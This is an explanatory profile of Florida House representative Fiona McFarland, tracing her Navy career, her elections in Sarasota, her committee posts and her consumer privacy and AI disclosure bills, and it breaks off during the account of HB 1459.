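# Fiona McFarland: from Navy officer to Florida House representative for Sarasota

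## How did Fiona McFarland get from the Navy to the Florida House?

Fiona McFarland is a Republican politician from Sarasota, a city on Florida's Gulf Coast, who won a seat in the Florida House of Representatives in November 2020. She had spent eight years as an active-duty Navy officer and about two as a management consultant, and had never run for office before. She won re-election in 2022 and 2024, and in autumn 2026 she was running again, against the Democrat Lisa Klein, as Barbor (2026) reported in *Lisa Klein challenges Fiona McFarland in House district 73*.

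McFarland's record is of interest outside Florida because states have written much of American law on personal data and artificial intelligence. When she took office, California had a general consumer privacy law, Congress had passed none, and other state legislatures were deciding whether to follow California. Florida is the third most populous state, so companies across the country have to pay attention to its laws. In her first session, McFarland carried a privacy bill that Governor Ron DeSantis had made a priority. By early 2026 she chaired the House's Information Technology Budget & Policy Subcommittee, according to *Fiona McFarland*, a page on the legislative tracking site FastDemocracy.

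### Naval service and consulting

McFarland, a New York native, entered the United States Naval Academy straight from high school. She majored in political science, captained the women's rowing team and graduated in 2008. The fullest account of what followed is a biography that FAV Summit, a Florida conference on automated vehicles, published in about 2023.

McFarland became a surface warfare officer, a Navy officer qualified to help run and command surface warships. New officers in this job work more with people and machinery than with tactics. An ensign, the lowest officer rank, takes charge of a division, the group of sailors responsible for one part of the ship, and stands watches while studying for the qualification. Many of those sailors know the equipment far better than the ensign does.

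McFarland served aboard the USS Preble, a guided-missile destroyer in San Diego, where she led the main propulsion division, which ran the ship's gas turbine engines. A mid-2020 profile in Florida Politics, a news site that covers state government, described her first day in charge of the division. About 30 sailors stood in formation, all more experienced than she was, and the chief asked her what they should do that day. She remembered it as the first time she had a responsibility she was not sure she could handle yet. She said giving orders could look black and white from the outside, but to the person giving them it was "a very weighty responsibility".

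Her duties ranged from approving requests for time off to damage control, the Navy's term for containing fire and flooding. McFarland explained damage control using the example of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in August 2017, after she had left active duty. Ten of its crew died. On each ship, certain officers have to inspect flooding compartments and seal them if necessary, and they cannot always get everyone out first. "That would have been me," she said. These are a candidate's own recollections, from a campaign that relied heavily on her service, and the profile quotes no shipmate. They show that she chose to emphasize to voters her experience of making quick decisions whose consequences fall on other people.

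From the Preble she went to the first crew of the USS Coronado, a littoral combat ship, a small, fast warship designed for coastal waters. New Politics' *State Representative Fiona McFarland*, a campaign-era biography by a group that recruits veterans to run for office, describes her as helping to build a "first-in-class" ship. That description is a little generous, since the Coronado's hull number, LCS 4, marks it as the fourth of its type, though a first crew does bring a new ship into service. During the same period McFarland studied for a master's degree in business administration at the University of North Carolina's Kenan-Flagler school. LobbyTools' *Legislator Profile* dates the degree from 2011 to 2013.

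By 2014 she was working at the Pentagon in the Navy Office of Information, which handles the service's dealings with the press and the public. Florida Politics reported that she was the office's assistant news director. The work brought her into regular contact with Congress, and she told the site that she came away with "a very negative taste of Capitol Hill", which struck her as partisan and inefficient.

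McFarland moved to the Navy Reserve in 2016. As a reservist she took part in multinational antisubmarine exercises above the Arctic Circle with the US European Command, and worked with the US Africa Command on cooperation with African partner countries. Sources disagree about her rank. Florida Politics, in June 2019 and again in the 2020 profile, and New Politics both called her a lieutenant commander. Help FL Vets' *Representative Fiona McFarland*, a biography from the Florida Veterans Foundation, a charity, lists her as a lieutenant, one grade lower. The biography is undated, but it mentions a House session opening on March 4, which fits 2025. An officer commissioned in 2008 would normally have made lieutenant commander within about ten years, so the lower rank is probably a mistake or left over from an older text. It is also unclear whether she still serves. In March 2026 Ballotpedia's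 *Fiona McFarland*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of American politics, still listed her in the Reserve, while Prediction Edge's *Fiona McFarland*, an unsigned profile from June, called her a former member.

Her civilian job in these years was at McKinsey and Company, the global management consulting firm. She worked there for two years, according to New Politics, probably from 2016 to 2018, since she was at the firm by 2016 and LobbyTools dates her move to Florida to 2018. According to FAV Summit, she advised senior executives of Fortune 500 companies on business and operations problems, and her clients came from media, consumer goods, manufacturing and advanced technology.

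One part of that work was directly relevant to her later career. Ogles (2021), in *McFarland Speaks at CPAC, Preps for Session*, wrote that she knew something about data privacy from working at McKinsey on "similar policies in the U.K." He did not name the client or describe the policies, and her published biographies do not mention the work. It is reasonable to think she entered the legislature with some exposure to the subject, but it is hard to tell how much from one sentence.

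### The 2020 race for District 72

The seat McFarland sought covered most of the city of Sarasota and was one of the few in Florida that either party could win. Republicans had held it from 2012, when the legislature drew its boundaries, until February 2018, and Donald Trump had carried the district by 4 points in 2016. Margaret Good, a Democrat, won the seat in a February 2018 special election that drew national press coverage, and kept it that November by fewer than 1,200 votes.

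McFarland entered the race in June 2019, soon after moving to the area, planning to run against Good. She reported raising $72,150 in her first month, including $20,000 she lent her campaign, according to Florida Politics. New Politics, which had mostly backed Democrats until then, endorsed her in July. Its support suited a candidate who talked about "purpose before partisanship". Within weeks, Good gave up the seat to run for Congress, sparing McFarland a difficult race against an incumbent.

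Two other Republicans sought the seat. Donna Barcomb sat on the Sarasota County Charter Review Board, had spent years on the public hospital board and had filed months before McFarland. Jason Miller, a lawyer, had run in 2018, and he stopped raising money once the pandemic began. McFarland had the most money by a wide margin. Just before the primary in August 2020, Florida Politics put her spending at more than $240,000 and Barcomb's at less than $67,000. Those figures somewhat overstate the gap, because Barcomb's stopped at the end of July and McFarland's ran into the last days of the campaign. McFarland's political committee, Friends of Sarasota, had spent nearly another $13,000. Florida Politics reported in August 2019 that much of her early money came from Texas and New York. Coverage of the race often mentioned her mother, K.T. McFarland, a deputy national security adviser under Trump,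 both for her national network of donors and as a target for Democrats.

McFarland was open to attack as a newcomer. She owned a home in Manatee County, outside the district, and lived in a condominium inside it. Barcomb also criticised her for using the phrase "Black Lives Matter" at a debate and for having worked at McKinsey, which Barcomb's side linked to American jobs moving to China. McFarland's campaign responded by criticising Barcomb's votes on the hospital district's property tax rate and on a measure backed by the Sovereign Citizen movement, whose adherents hold that much of government has no legal authority over them. Some Republicans doubted that McFarland was conservative enough on abortion and policing.

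Even with all that money, McFarland won by only 263 votes. Ballotpedia lists 7,754 votes for her (43.2 percent), 7,491 for Barcomb (41.8 percent) and 2,689 for Miller (15.0 percent). News reports gave a margin of 266, based on an earlier and slightly smaller tally. Miller received more than ten times as many votes as McFarland's margin over Barcomb, and most Republican primary voters chose someone other than McFarland.

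Her Democratic opponent in November was Drake Buckman, a trial lawyer with longtime ties to Sarasota. He too pressed the residency question, and he attacked Republican leaders over the pandemic. A St. Pete Polls survey in mid-October showed him 4 points ahead, and the firm's last survey showed McFarland ahead by 1 point, 48 to 47. She won by more than 9 points, 54.6 percent to 45.4, with 54,902 votes to his 45,617.

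Several things probably contributed to that result, and their effects are hard to separate. Florida Politics wrote on election night both that Buckman had raised significantly more and that McFarland had outraised every other contender. The second statement fits the figures better, because Buckman had raised $65,754 by mid-August, when McFarland had already spent several times that. But most of her money had gone on beating Barcomb, and at the end of October she had about $22,000 left in her campaign account to Buckman's $52,000. According to the same election-night report, Buckman spent and campaigned far less than Good had in 2018. McFarland's campaign knocked on 34,000 doors, with masks and at a distance, according to Florida Politics, and a former county commissioner who had wondered whether people would welcome callers in a pandemic found that many were glad to talk. Florida Republicans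 also had a good year generally, gaining five House seats.

McFarland's campaign promises centred on the pandemic. In *State Representative District 72* (2020), a questionnaire for the local newspaper Your Observer, she listed her priorities as bringing the state safely out of the pandemic, investing in infrastructure and the environment, and reviving the economy. Most of her other answers were conventionally Republican. She opposed raising taxes, expanding Medicaid (the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes) and any government regulation of private-sector wages. She supported higher pay for teachers, DeSantis's spending on water quality and an overhaul of the state's unemployment system. In Ogles (2020), *Republicans Prioritize Pandemic in District 72 race*, she argued that the ability to adapt would matter more in the next legislature than any particular agenda item,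 and cited her naval background as evidence that she could adapt.

None of this concerned technology or privacy. The newspaper asked her a dozen or so questions, on subjects from short-term rentals to arts funding, but none about data or technology companies. Local coverage of the primary and general election did not mention the subject either, and New Politics summed up her programme as job growth, deregulation and care for the state's natural resources. McFarland entered the House without a mandate on consumer privacy, but by March 1, 2021, less than four months after the election, she was preparing to carry the governor's bill on it.

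### How the Florida House works

The Florida Legislature has a 40-member Senate and a 120-member House. House members serve two-year terms, and the state constitution bars them from the ballot once they have served eight consecutive years, a limit McFarland reaches in 2028.

Republicans held 78 of the 120 House seats when McFarland arrived. They remained the larger party after the November 2026 election, when Democrats reached 50 seats, as Byrnes (2026) reported in *After recount, Brevard County sends Democrat No. 50 to the Florida House*. The majority in effect chooses the Speaker, who appoints the committee chairs and decides which committees must hear each bill. A Republican with the Speaker's confidence can therefore get a good deal done in a first term, while a Democrat may never get a hearing for an identical bill.

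The regular session lasts 60 days, opening in March in odd-numbered years and January in even-numbered years. Committees begin considering bills in the weeks beforehand. A member files a bill, and other members can add their names as co-introducers to show support. House bills (HB) have odd numbers and Senate bills (SB) have even numbers. The Speaker then sends the bill to committees, often two or three, which consider it in turn. Each committee can approve, amend or reject the bill, but its chair can also stop the bill by leaving it off the agenda, and many bills fail this way.

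Each time a committee rewrites a bill, it adopts a committee substitute, and the clerks add "CS/" to the front of the bill's number. One of McFarland's 2026 bills, on transportation, became CS/CS/CS/HB 543 after three committees rewrote it. The bill still failed, according to LegiList's *Fiona McFarland*, a page on a small independent bill tracker. A bill that clears its committees goes to the full House, where members can amend it again before the final vote.

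The Senate must also pass the bill. Sponsors usually arrange for a companion bill on the same subject in the other chamber, so that both chambers can work at once. Committees often amend the two versions differently, but both chambers must pass the same text before the governor can sign or veto it. In the last days of a session, the House and Senate may send a bill back and forth, each restoring its own wording. If they don't agree on a text before the 60-day session ends, the bill fails, even if both chambers have passed a version by large majorities, and its sponsor has to file a new one the following year.

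## What posts has McFarland held in the House?

McFarland has served under three Speakers, and a fourth, Sam Garrison, took over in November 2026. Speakers change every two years, and McFarland's assignments have changed considerably with them. The vote counts below come from Ballotpedia.

| Election | District | Democratic opponent | McFarland's vote | Opponent's vote | Speaker for the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
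| November 2020 | 72 | Drake Buckman | 54,902 (54.6%) | 45,617 (45.4%) | Chris Sprowls |
| November 2022 | 73 | Derek Reich | 51,795 (56.3%) | 40,271 (43.7%) | Paul Renner |
| November 2024 | 73 | Derek Reich | 61,212 (56.3%) | 47,548 (43.7%) | Daniel Perez |
| November 2026 | 73 | Lisa Klein | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Sam Garrison |

### The first term and the new district map

In December 2020, Sprowls announced committee assignments for two annual sessions. According to the membership list in Florida Politics (2020), McFarland was not among the Republicans he put on the full Appropriations Committee, the House's main budget panel, which is unsurprising for a newcomer. Any prominence she had in her first term came mostly from a bill, the governor's privacy proposal, rather than from a committee post.

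McFarland's Sarasota seat changed from District 72 to District 73 when Florida's new House map took effect with the November 2022 election. States redraw their legislative districts after each ten-year census so that the districts hold roughly equal numbers of people. McFarland in effect swapped numbers with Tommy Gregory, a fellow Republican who had represented the old District 73, so the two incumbents didn't have to run against each other.

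Because of the swap, some directories can mislead readers about how long McFarland has served. Ballotpedia's entry opens by saying that she took office on November 8, 2022, which is true only of District 73, though it later lists her two years in District 72. Her term limit falls in 2028 because it applies to years in the House, whatever the district's number. Counting from 2022 would wrongly put it in 2030. LobbyTools correctly counts from 2020.

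She had no Republican challenger in 2022 or 2024, and she faced the same Democrat, a teacher named Derek Reich, both times. She beat Reich by about 12.5 points in 2022, compared with about 9 points over Buckman, though the new boundaries make the two margins hard to compare. Nearly 17,000 more people voted in the 2024 race against Reich than in the 2022 one, but each candidate's share was the same to a tenth of a point. Either party could have won the seat when she first took it, but by 2024 she had a settled advantage in the district that replaced it.

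### Transportation, 2022 to 2024

Renner, who led a Republican majority of 85 members, gave McFarland her first known chairmanship, of the Transportation & Modals Subcommittee ("modals" are modes of transport). It was one of three subcommittees under the Infrastructure Strategies Committee. One of the others dealt with farming and conservation, and the other with water. Florida Daily's *Paul Renner Names Committee Chairs, Vice Chairs in the Florida House* lists all the appointments.

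As chair, she could advance or stall any transport bill that Renner sent to her panel. She had much less say over transport spending, because the House under Renner assigned policy and spending to different committees. The Infrastructure & Tourism Appropriations Subcommittee, under Alex Andrade, worked on that part of the budget.

The post brought her into contact with the automated-vehicle industry. While she held the chair, FAV Summit, a conference on automated vehicles, published a biography that credits her with moving Florida towards "a more innovative and tech-forward transportation landscape" but cites no bill, hearing or vote. The conference had reason to be generous to the legislator who chaired the transport panel, so the biography is better evidence that the industry valued McFarland than that she changed the law. Her interest in transport outlasted the chairmanship. HB 543, the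 transportation bill that three committees rewrote in 2026, came two years after she gave up the post.

FAV Summit also lists her other seats from this period, on the parent Infrastructure Strategies Committee and on the subcommittees for civil justice, for regulatory reform and economic development, and for energy, communications and cybersecurity. The last, chaired by Mike Giallombardo, was the closest to technology. A separate panel, State Administration & Technology Appropriations, under Demi Busatta Cabrera, handled spending on state technology, so a legislator examining a failed state computer project would have had to go through both.

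### Schools, then information technology

Perez became Speaker after the 2024 election and reorganised the committees. He first gave McFarland an education post, as chair of the Student Academic Success Subcommittee for the 2025 session. Florida Politics listed her among seven subcommittee chairs from Southwest Florida. Two members from neighbouring areas were given full committees, with James Buchanan of Venice chairing Commerce and Will Robinson of Bradenton chairing State Affairs.

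McFarland's new education panel and an Education Administration Subcommittee replaced older panels on school choice and education quality, according to Pineapple Report's *Florida House revamps education committees, announces members*. Perez wanted the House to stop treating schools and universities as separate subjects. In his memorandum on the new structure (Florida House, 2024), he called education "a singular enterprise" that should prepare children for college or a profession. Each education subcommittee therefore covered everything from preschool to university, with work divided by type of issue instead of type of institution. McFarland also sat on the PreK-12 Budget Subcommittee, so she had a vote on school spending while chairing a policy panel.

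The same memorandum created the Information Technology Budget & Policy Subcommittee, which McFarland later led. Perez complained that Florida put hundreds of millions of dollars into computer systems with "no clear information technology policy strategy". In a Florida Politics report on the panel's first members, he said that projects kept failing and that the state's response had been to "create, dissolve, and recreate a technology agency". He also objected that the Legislature made technology policy in private conversations or in budget proviso, the conditions lawmakers attach to specific spending items. According to Florida Politics' *House to be ‘leaner’ under Daniel Perez*, the new panel was to examine in an open forum every technology project proposed for the state budget.

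McFarland joined the panel at the start as an ordinary member. Perez made John Snyder chair and Kevin Steele vice chair. Snyder owned a recruitment and payroll company that relied heavily on technology, and Steele had founded a health care data company. Florida Politics also noted the technical expertise of two more members, Giallombardo and Monique Miller, who both had backgrounds in cybersecurity. It described McFarland only as a Navy reservist, although she had carried the governor's privacy bill less than four years earlier.

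Perez changed committee posts again before the 2026 session. Florida Politics reported that Snyder left to run the agriculture and natural resources budget panel and McFarland took over the information technology panel. She therefore chaired it for the 2026 session, not Perez's full two-year term. Steele remained vice chair. Alex Rizo took over the Student Academic Success Subcommittee, where McFarland kept a seat.

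### What the technology chair could do

This subcommittee dealt with both money and policy, while most House subcommittees deal with only one. It had two parent committees, Budget and State Affairs, so the Florida House membership list for 2026 prints its roster under each. The subcommittee had 18 members, 13 of them Republicans.

The subcommittee recommended a technology budget for each state agency to the Budget Committee, then monitored how the agency spent it. It also oversaw IT contracts and IT governance, meaning who makes decisions about the state's systems. The Florida House (2024) lists both duties in its description of committee jurisdictions. A chair who doubted an agency's plans could therefore question the contract and the budget request in the same committee. The subcommittee could also hear technology bills, including one of McFarland's on provenance data, the information attached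 to a digital file that records where it came from.

The subcommittee could only make recommendations, which the 30-member Budget Committee could overrule. McFarland also sat on the Budget and State Affairs committees, so she could defend her subcommittee's work before both parent committees.

She used the post most clearly in the 2026 budget negotiations. When the House and Senate write different budgets, each chamber appoints negotiators, called conferees, who meet by subject to settle the differences. A list of House conferees published by the Florida Senate (2026) names McFarland as "Co-chair for IT Budget" in the group on transportation and economic development, alongside the group's House chair, Jason Shoaf. She did not belong to the House subcommittee that had prepared that part of the budget, but her technology post gave her a role in negotiating its technology spending. The list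 does not show which projects the conferees kept or cut, so it is not enough to judge how much difference she made.

In 2026 McFarland held seven committee seats, only one of which, information technology, was devoted to technology. She also sat on Budget, State Affairs, two education panels (PreK-12 Budget and Student Academic Success), Industries & Professional Activities, and the Security & Threat Assessment Committee. The three panels she chaired between 2022 and 2026 were all subcommittees, which rank below the full committees that Buchanan and Robinson led.

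### The 2026 election and the new House

McFarland filed for the Republican primary of August 18, 2026. Klein, her opponent in November, was the second teacher the Democrats had run against her. Barbor reported that Klein had worked in public schools and wanted changes in education. McFarland now had a record on education after leading an education panel for a year.

The election was a good one for Florida Democrats, but *Midterm results* (2026), from the Sarasota community radio station WSLR, reported that the national "blue wave" had missed the area. It put county turnout at a record 67.3 percent. McFarland therefore probably won, but the report covers the area as a whole, and her own result remains unconfirmed.

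Democrats won their fiftieth House seat when Dan McDow defeated Monique Miller after a recount, according to Byrnes. Miller was one of the cybersecurity specialists on the technology subcommittee, McFarland's former panel. With 50 Democrats, the House has at most 70 Republicans, compared with 85 under Renner.

On November 5, before he formally became Speaker, Garrison sent members a memo adding two standing committees and reviving a third, on public corruption, without saying who would run them (Sexton, 2026, *Incoming Florida House speaker recreates committee to eye public corruption*). He named committee chairs on November 9 (Sexton, 2026, *Speaker Designate Sam Garrison names committee chairs*). McFarland's post for the new term is unconfirmed, and so is whether she kept the technology subcommittee.

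McFarland already knows the new Speaker, Garrison, who was vice chair of Infrastructure Strategies when she ran its transportation subcommittee. The two also sat on the Budget Committee together in 2026. *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026) reports that he urged the chamber to treat the dangers of AI as urgent when the term opened on November 17. A member with McFarland's background could therefore be useful to him.

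If she did win, she is now in her fourth term, with two regular sessions left, in 2027 and 2028. The term limit would then require her to take a break before returning to the House, but she could run for the state Senate in 2028.

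## How did consumer privacy become McFarland's first major issue?

On February 15, 2021, McFarland appeared beside DeSantis and Sprowls as they announced their support for a consumer privacy law. She filed the bill, HB 969, the same day. She sponsored a privacy bill in each of her first three sessions. The first two failed, largely because the House wanted individuals to be able to sue companies and the Senate did not. A Senate bill replaced the third and became the Florida Digital Bill of Rights, a much narrower law that leaves enforcement to the state.

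### Whose idea was it?

Most of the evidence suggests the leadership chose the subject. DeSantis and Sprowls presented privacy as the second part of a campaign against large technology companies. Two weeks earlier they had proposed fining social media companies $100,000 a day for banning political candidates, according to Florida Politics' *Ron DeSantis announces second skirmish in Big Tech battle* (2021). Sprowls was already interested in privacy and had led the push for a 2020 law that stops life, disability and long-term care insurers from using customers' DNA data. Senate President Wilton Simpson also backed the issue, as the lobbying firm McGuireWoods Consulting reported in *Florida House Moving on Major Consumer Data Privacy Legislation* (2021). New members rarely get that kind of support for their own ideas, and McFarland had not campaigned on privacy.

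Her consulting work on similar policies in Britain may help explain why she got the bill, but coverage of the announcement does not show how Sprowls chose her. Her later work is better evidence of her own commitment. The bill's official history, the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/CS/HB 969* (2021), shows that she took five amendments to the first committee, seven to the second and a complete rewrite to the third. The governor's announcement had included only a "limited" right for individuals to sue, and one of her amendments widened it considerably. She also kept working on privacy after Sprowls left office. The leadership probably gave her the subject, and she then did much of the work of turning it into detailed legislation.

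McFarland told the first committee that Florida had not "merely" copied another state's bill. HB 969 borrowed language from California's two privacy laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Governor Backs Data Privacy Bill Akin to California Laws* (2021), but differed from them in places.

### What HB 969 would have done

The bill applied to for-profit companies that did business in Florida and decided how to use people's personal information. As filed, it covered any such company that had annual revenue above $25 million, dealt in the data of at least 50,000 consumers or devices, or got at least half its revenue from selling or sharing data. McFarland's April rewrite, the Florida House of Representatives' *Committee/Subcommittee Amendment* (2021), raised the revenue figure to $50 million and required a company to meet two of these three tests. A small business with a popular website would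 usually be exempt unless it got at least half its revenue from selling or sharing data.

A customer of a covered company could ask for a copy of the information it held about her. The company had 45 days to reply and could extend this once by another 45. It also had to explain where it got the information and what kinds of companies received it. She could ask the company to correct mistakes or delete information, although it could keep what it needed to complete a purchase or obey the law. Requests were free, but the company did not have to provide copies more than twice a year.

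A separate link on the company's homepage would let a consumer stop it from selling or sharing her data. "Sharing" would include giving data to others for advertising, even without payment. IAPP (2021), the publication of an association of privacy professionals, reported that McFarland told the first committee other states had "stopped at sell". A company would need permission to sell or share the data of anyone under 16, from a parent if the child was 12 or under and otherwise from the teenager.

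At the same hearing, McFarland called other states' exemptions for whole industries "loopholes" and said Florida would not make them. She later compromised, and the version that went to the House floor exempted many medical records and credit reports, and some information held by banks. But a bank could not use its exemption to sell customers' data to advertisers.

The state's Department of Legal Affairs, which the attorney general heads, could sue companies under Florida's general law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. McFarland's later AI bills also relied on that law. Penalties could reach $10,000 for each willful violation, and three times as much if the company knew the consumer was 16 or younger. The department could first give a company 45 days to fix the problem.

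Individuals could also sue under a private right of action. As filed, the bill allowed this only when poor security had exposed someone's data. McFarland's amendments also let consumers sue a company that ignored a valid request to correct or delete data, kept selling or sharing their data after they had opted out, or sold a child's data without permission. A court could award between $100 and $750 per incident, or the consumer's actual losses if they were higher, plus legal fees.

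Both the House and Senate texts would cover a retailer with $80 million in annual revenue that sells information about 120,000 Florida customers to advertisers. If one customer opted out but the retailer kept selling her purchase history, under the House text she could sue for at least $100, ask a judge to stop the sales and recover her legal fees if she won. Under the Senate text, the retailer would still have to stop within 10 business days, but if it didn't, she could only complain to the attorney general and hope the state took up the case. If the retailer ignored 1,000 such requests, it could owe $100,000 to $750,000 in damages under the House text, assuming one incident per customer.

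### The fight over the right to sue

HB 969 passed its three House committees 18–0, 17–0 and 22–0, but several members who voted for it were uneasy about lawsuits. Dan Daley, a Democrat who added his name to the bill, said the bill's broad right to sue gave him "a lot of heartburn". Tommy Gregory, a Republican, shared the concern, according to Florida Politics.

Business groups objected to the cost of complying and the cost of being sued. Brewster Bevis of Associated Industries of Florida, a business lobby, told the first committee that the bill would catch companies it was not aimed at and would cost a business with fewer than 20 employees $50,000. McFarland said of companies without reasonable data security, "I don't frankly think you deserve protection of the law". Her April rewrite addressed Bevis's objection by taking most small businesses out of the bill. According to the Florida House's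 *House of Representatives Staff Analysis* (2021), many of the remaining companies already followed similar rules elsewhere.

The objection about lawsuits was harder to answer. William Large, president of the Florida Justice Reform Institute, which campaigns to limit litigation, compared the bill to Florida's personal injury protection system for car insurance, in which small claims can produce large legal fees. The Personal Insurance Federation of Florida, the insurers' trade group, warned of a "lawsuit mill" in *Data Privacy Bills Should Not Become Lawsuit Mills* (2021). Both said the right to recover legal fees would make the problem worse.

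Evidence from other states gave their concern some support. An Illinois law on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, had led to several lawsuits, and the state's highest court had ruled in 2019 that people could sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself. California allowed individuals to sue only over certain data breaches, and about 50 suits had been filed there by July 2020, according to the House analysis. HB 969 gave consumers more grounds to sue than California did, so it would probably have led to more cases relative to the number of companies covered.

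Privacy groups thought companies needed to fear such lawsuits. In *Florida House of Representatives Passes Florida Privacy Protection Act*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, argued that a few hundred dollars matters little in one case but can be a powerful incentive when many people sue. Without that threat, it said, companies might ignore the law because they thought the state was unlikely to catch them. The Consumer Federation of America and other groups (2021) argued that online data collection was too vast for any single regulator to police. McFarland told the House that "no one is a better advocate for their own privacy than themselves".

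Consumer Reports, the product-testing and consumer advocacy organisation, also favoured the House's approach to enforcement. But it criticised the House for leaving out a rule in the Senate bill that would have required companies to obey a privacy setting in a person's browser, so that people would not have to opt out separately at hundreds of websites.

About 350 lobbyists had weighed in on the bill by the time the House voted on April 21, according to Florida Politics (2021). It passed 118–1, with only Republican Anthony Sabatini opposed. But the Senate Rules Committee had already voted 11–5 on April 6 for a version of the companion bill with no private right of action, as the IAPP reported in *Whittled Florida privacy bill moves forward* (2021).

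On April 28, Senator Jennifer Bradley, the Republican who sponsored that companion, replaced the whole text of HB 969 with her own. The Senate passed it 29–11 the next day and sent it back to the House with one day left in the session. The House never voted on the Senate version, and the bill died on April 30. The law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson, in *Privacy Bill Essentials* (2021), attributed the bill's failure to the disagreement over whether individuals could sue.

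The House could have accepted Bradley's text and given Floridians most of the same rights that year. Virginia had just passed a privacy law that only its attorney general could enforce. Because the House held out for the right to sue, the session ended without a privacy law.

### HB 9 in 2022

McFarland tried again the next year with HB 9. It kept the test requiring a company to meet two of three conditions, with the same $50 million revenue figure. It also kept a right to sue, but a narrower one that applied only to companies above certain revenue levels, according to The National Law Review. The bill would also have required the attorney general to report to the Legislature each year.

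These changes did not win over business groups. Florida TaxWatch, a research group, estimated that privacy legislation could cost the state's economy $21 billion, down from $36.5 billion for a 2021 version. Florida Politics reported that the estimate fell largely because the bill now left out most small businesses. McFarland accepted that companies would have costs, but said they should weigh them against the value of the data they were profiting from. She also said she did not think Big Tech was evil, a softer line than DeSantis had taken.

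The House passed HB 9 by 103–8 in early March 2022, with seven Democrats and one Republican against. Chip LaMarca, a Republican who had voted for HB 969 hoping it would improve, said he now worried about lawsuits against Florida employers such as the supermarket chain Publix. Sprowls praised McFarland for resisting an "onslaught of special interest opposition". McFarland complained that lawmakers could not keep rewriting a bill "until it applies to no one" because lobbyists wanted exemptions.

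Fewer than ten days remained in the session, and Bradley's new Senate bill, which again let only the attorney general sue, had not received a committee hearing. HB 9 died without a Senate vote. It had lost more support in the House than HB 969 had, but the Senate was still the main obstacle.

### The law that passed in 2023

McFarland also sponsored the 2023 House bill, HB 1547. The Florida Senate's *CS/HB 1547* (2023) lists her as the sponsor, although an April bulletin from Associated Industries of Florida (2023) names another Republican, Traci Koster, in connection with a committee hearing. The bill combined privacy rights with online protections for children and a ban on government officials asking social media companies to remove posts. Its official summary still listed a private right of action.

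On May 2 the House set HB 1547 aside and instead took up its Senate companion, SB 262, sponsored by Bradley. McFarland filed the House's amendments to that bill, and the House passed it 106–10 the next day. The Senate changed her amendments and approved the result 40–0, and the House agreed 110–2 on May 4, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/SB 262* (2023). DeSantis signed the bill, which created the Florida Digital Bill of Rights, on June 6.

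| Text | Companies covered | Could individuals sue? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 969, House version (2021) | Two of three: revenue above $50 million; data on 50,000 consumers; half of revenue from selling or sharing data | Yes | Passed House 118–1, died |
| HB 969, Senate version (2021) | Data on 100,000 consumers, or on 25,000 if half of revenue came from selling data | No | Passed Senate 29–11, died |
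| HB 9 (2022) | Same three tests as the 2021 House version | Yes, but only larger companies | Passed House 103–8, died |
| SB 262 (2023) | Mainly companies with revenue above $1 billion that also meet a technology test | No | Became law |

The new law gives consumers rights to see, correct and delete their data, much as HB 969 would have done, but against far fewer companies. To be covered, a company must have more than $1 billion in annual revenue and generally must also get at least half its revenue from online advertising, run a smart speaker service with a voice assistant, or operate an app store with at least 250,000 apps. Only the Department of Legal Affairs can enforce the law, but it can seek up to $50,000 per violation, five times the maximum for a willful violation under HB 969.

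Business groups therefore got the two changes they had most wanted in 2021, although Associated Industries still opposed HB 1547. The Senate text that the House let die in 2021 would have covered many more companies than the law that passed. Like that law, it gave individuals no right to sue.

### Enforcement since 2024

The law took effect on July 1, 2024. Like HB 9, it requires the attorney general to publish an annual report. The *Florida Digital Bill of Rights Annual Enforcement Report* (2026), from the attorney general's office, covers 2025, when the office received 1,496 complaints and inquiries. It closed 685 because they fell outside the law and 568 because they were legally insufficient, together more than four-fifths of the total. The report does not break down the reasons further, but because the law exempts most companies, many complaints are bound to fail.

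The office sent companies 186 notices of alleged violations and resolved 64 of them without going to court. It had one lawsuit under way and had collected no penalties. These figures can't show whether EPIC was right that companies would ignore a law only the state could enforce, because they measure complaints rather than how many companies comply.

The lawsuit was against Roku, whose devices and software let people stream video on their televisions. Attorney General James Uthmeier filed it on October 13, 2025, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) called it the first major enforcement action under the law. The state alleged that Roku had collected and sold sensitive data about children, including viewing habits and voice recordings, without the parental consent the law requires. It also accused Roku of misleading people about how well its privacy controls worked.

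Florida and Roku settled on June 26, 2026, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Florida AG and Roku Resolve Children's Data Privacy Enforcement Action* (2026). Roku paid no fine, and the settlement included no finding of wrongdoing. The company agreed to give parents more control over their children's streaming, at an estimated engineering cost of $25 million. In *Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier and Roku Announce Resolution*, the Florida Attorney General's Office said it expected the changes to reach users nationwide within twelve months.

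## How did McFarland move from privacy to artificial intelligence?

In January 2024, seven months after DeSantis signed the Florida Digital Bill of Rights, McFarland filed a broad bill on artificial intelligence, HB 1459. It would have required companies to tell people when they were dealing with AI, much as her privacy bills would have required companies to tell people what data they held. Parts of HB 1459 became law through a Senate bill. In 2025 she sponsored a narrower bill, HB 369, to help people check whether AI had made an image they saw online, but it died without a vote of the full House.

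### HB 1459 and the laws of 2024

In 2023, legislators in 31 states introduced at least 191 AI bills, and 14 became law, according to *Advanced Technology* (2024), the Florida House staff analysis of McFarland's bill.

Under HB 1459, anyone who offered AI content or technology to the Florida public for a commercial purpose would have to write standards for alerting consumers that AI had generated the content, and for making it recognisable to other AI systems. A business that used AI to communicate with customers would have to say so clearly on its homepage. State agencies would have to tell people when they were interacting with AI, and ensure that any confidential information the system could access stayed confidential.

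As it stood at the end of January, the Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to advanced technology* (2024) defined AI broadly enough to cover software that uses statistics to make recommendations, so an online shop's product suggestions might have counted as well as its chatbot. The bill did not describe an adequate warning, so companies would have had to work that out for themselves unless the Department of Legal Affairs wrote rules.

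Only the department could enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. McFarland had spent two sessions trying to let people sue companies over privacy, and that provision had done the most to stop HB 969 and HB 9. This bill expressly ruled out private lawsuits.

The bill also dealt with AI-generated child sexual abuse material. House staff cited the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material online. In September 2023 its analysts found that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. The analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal.

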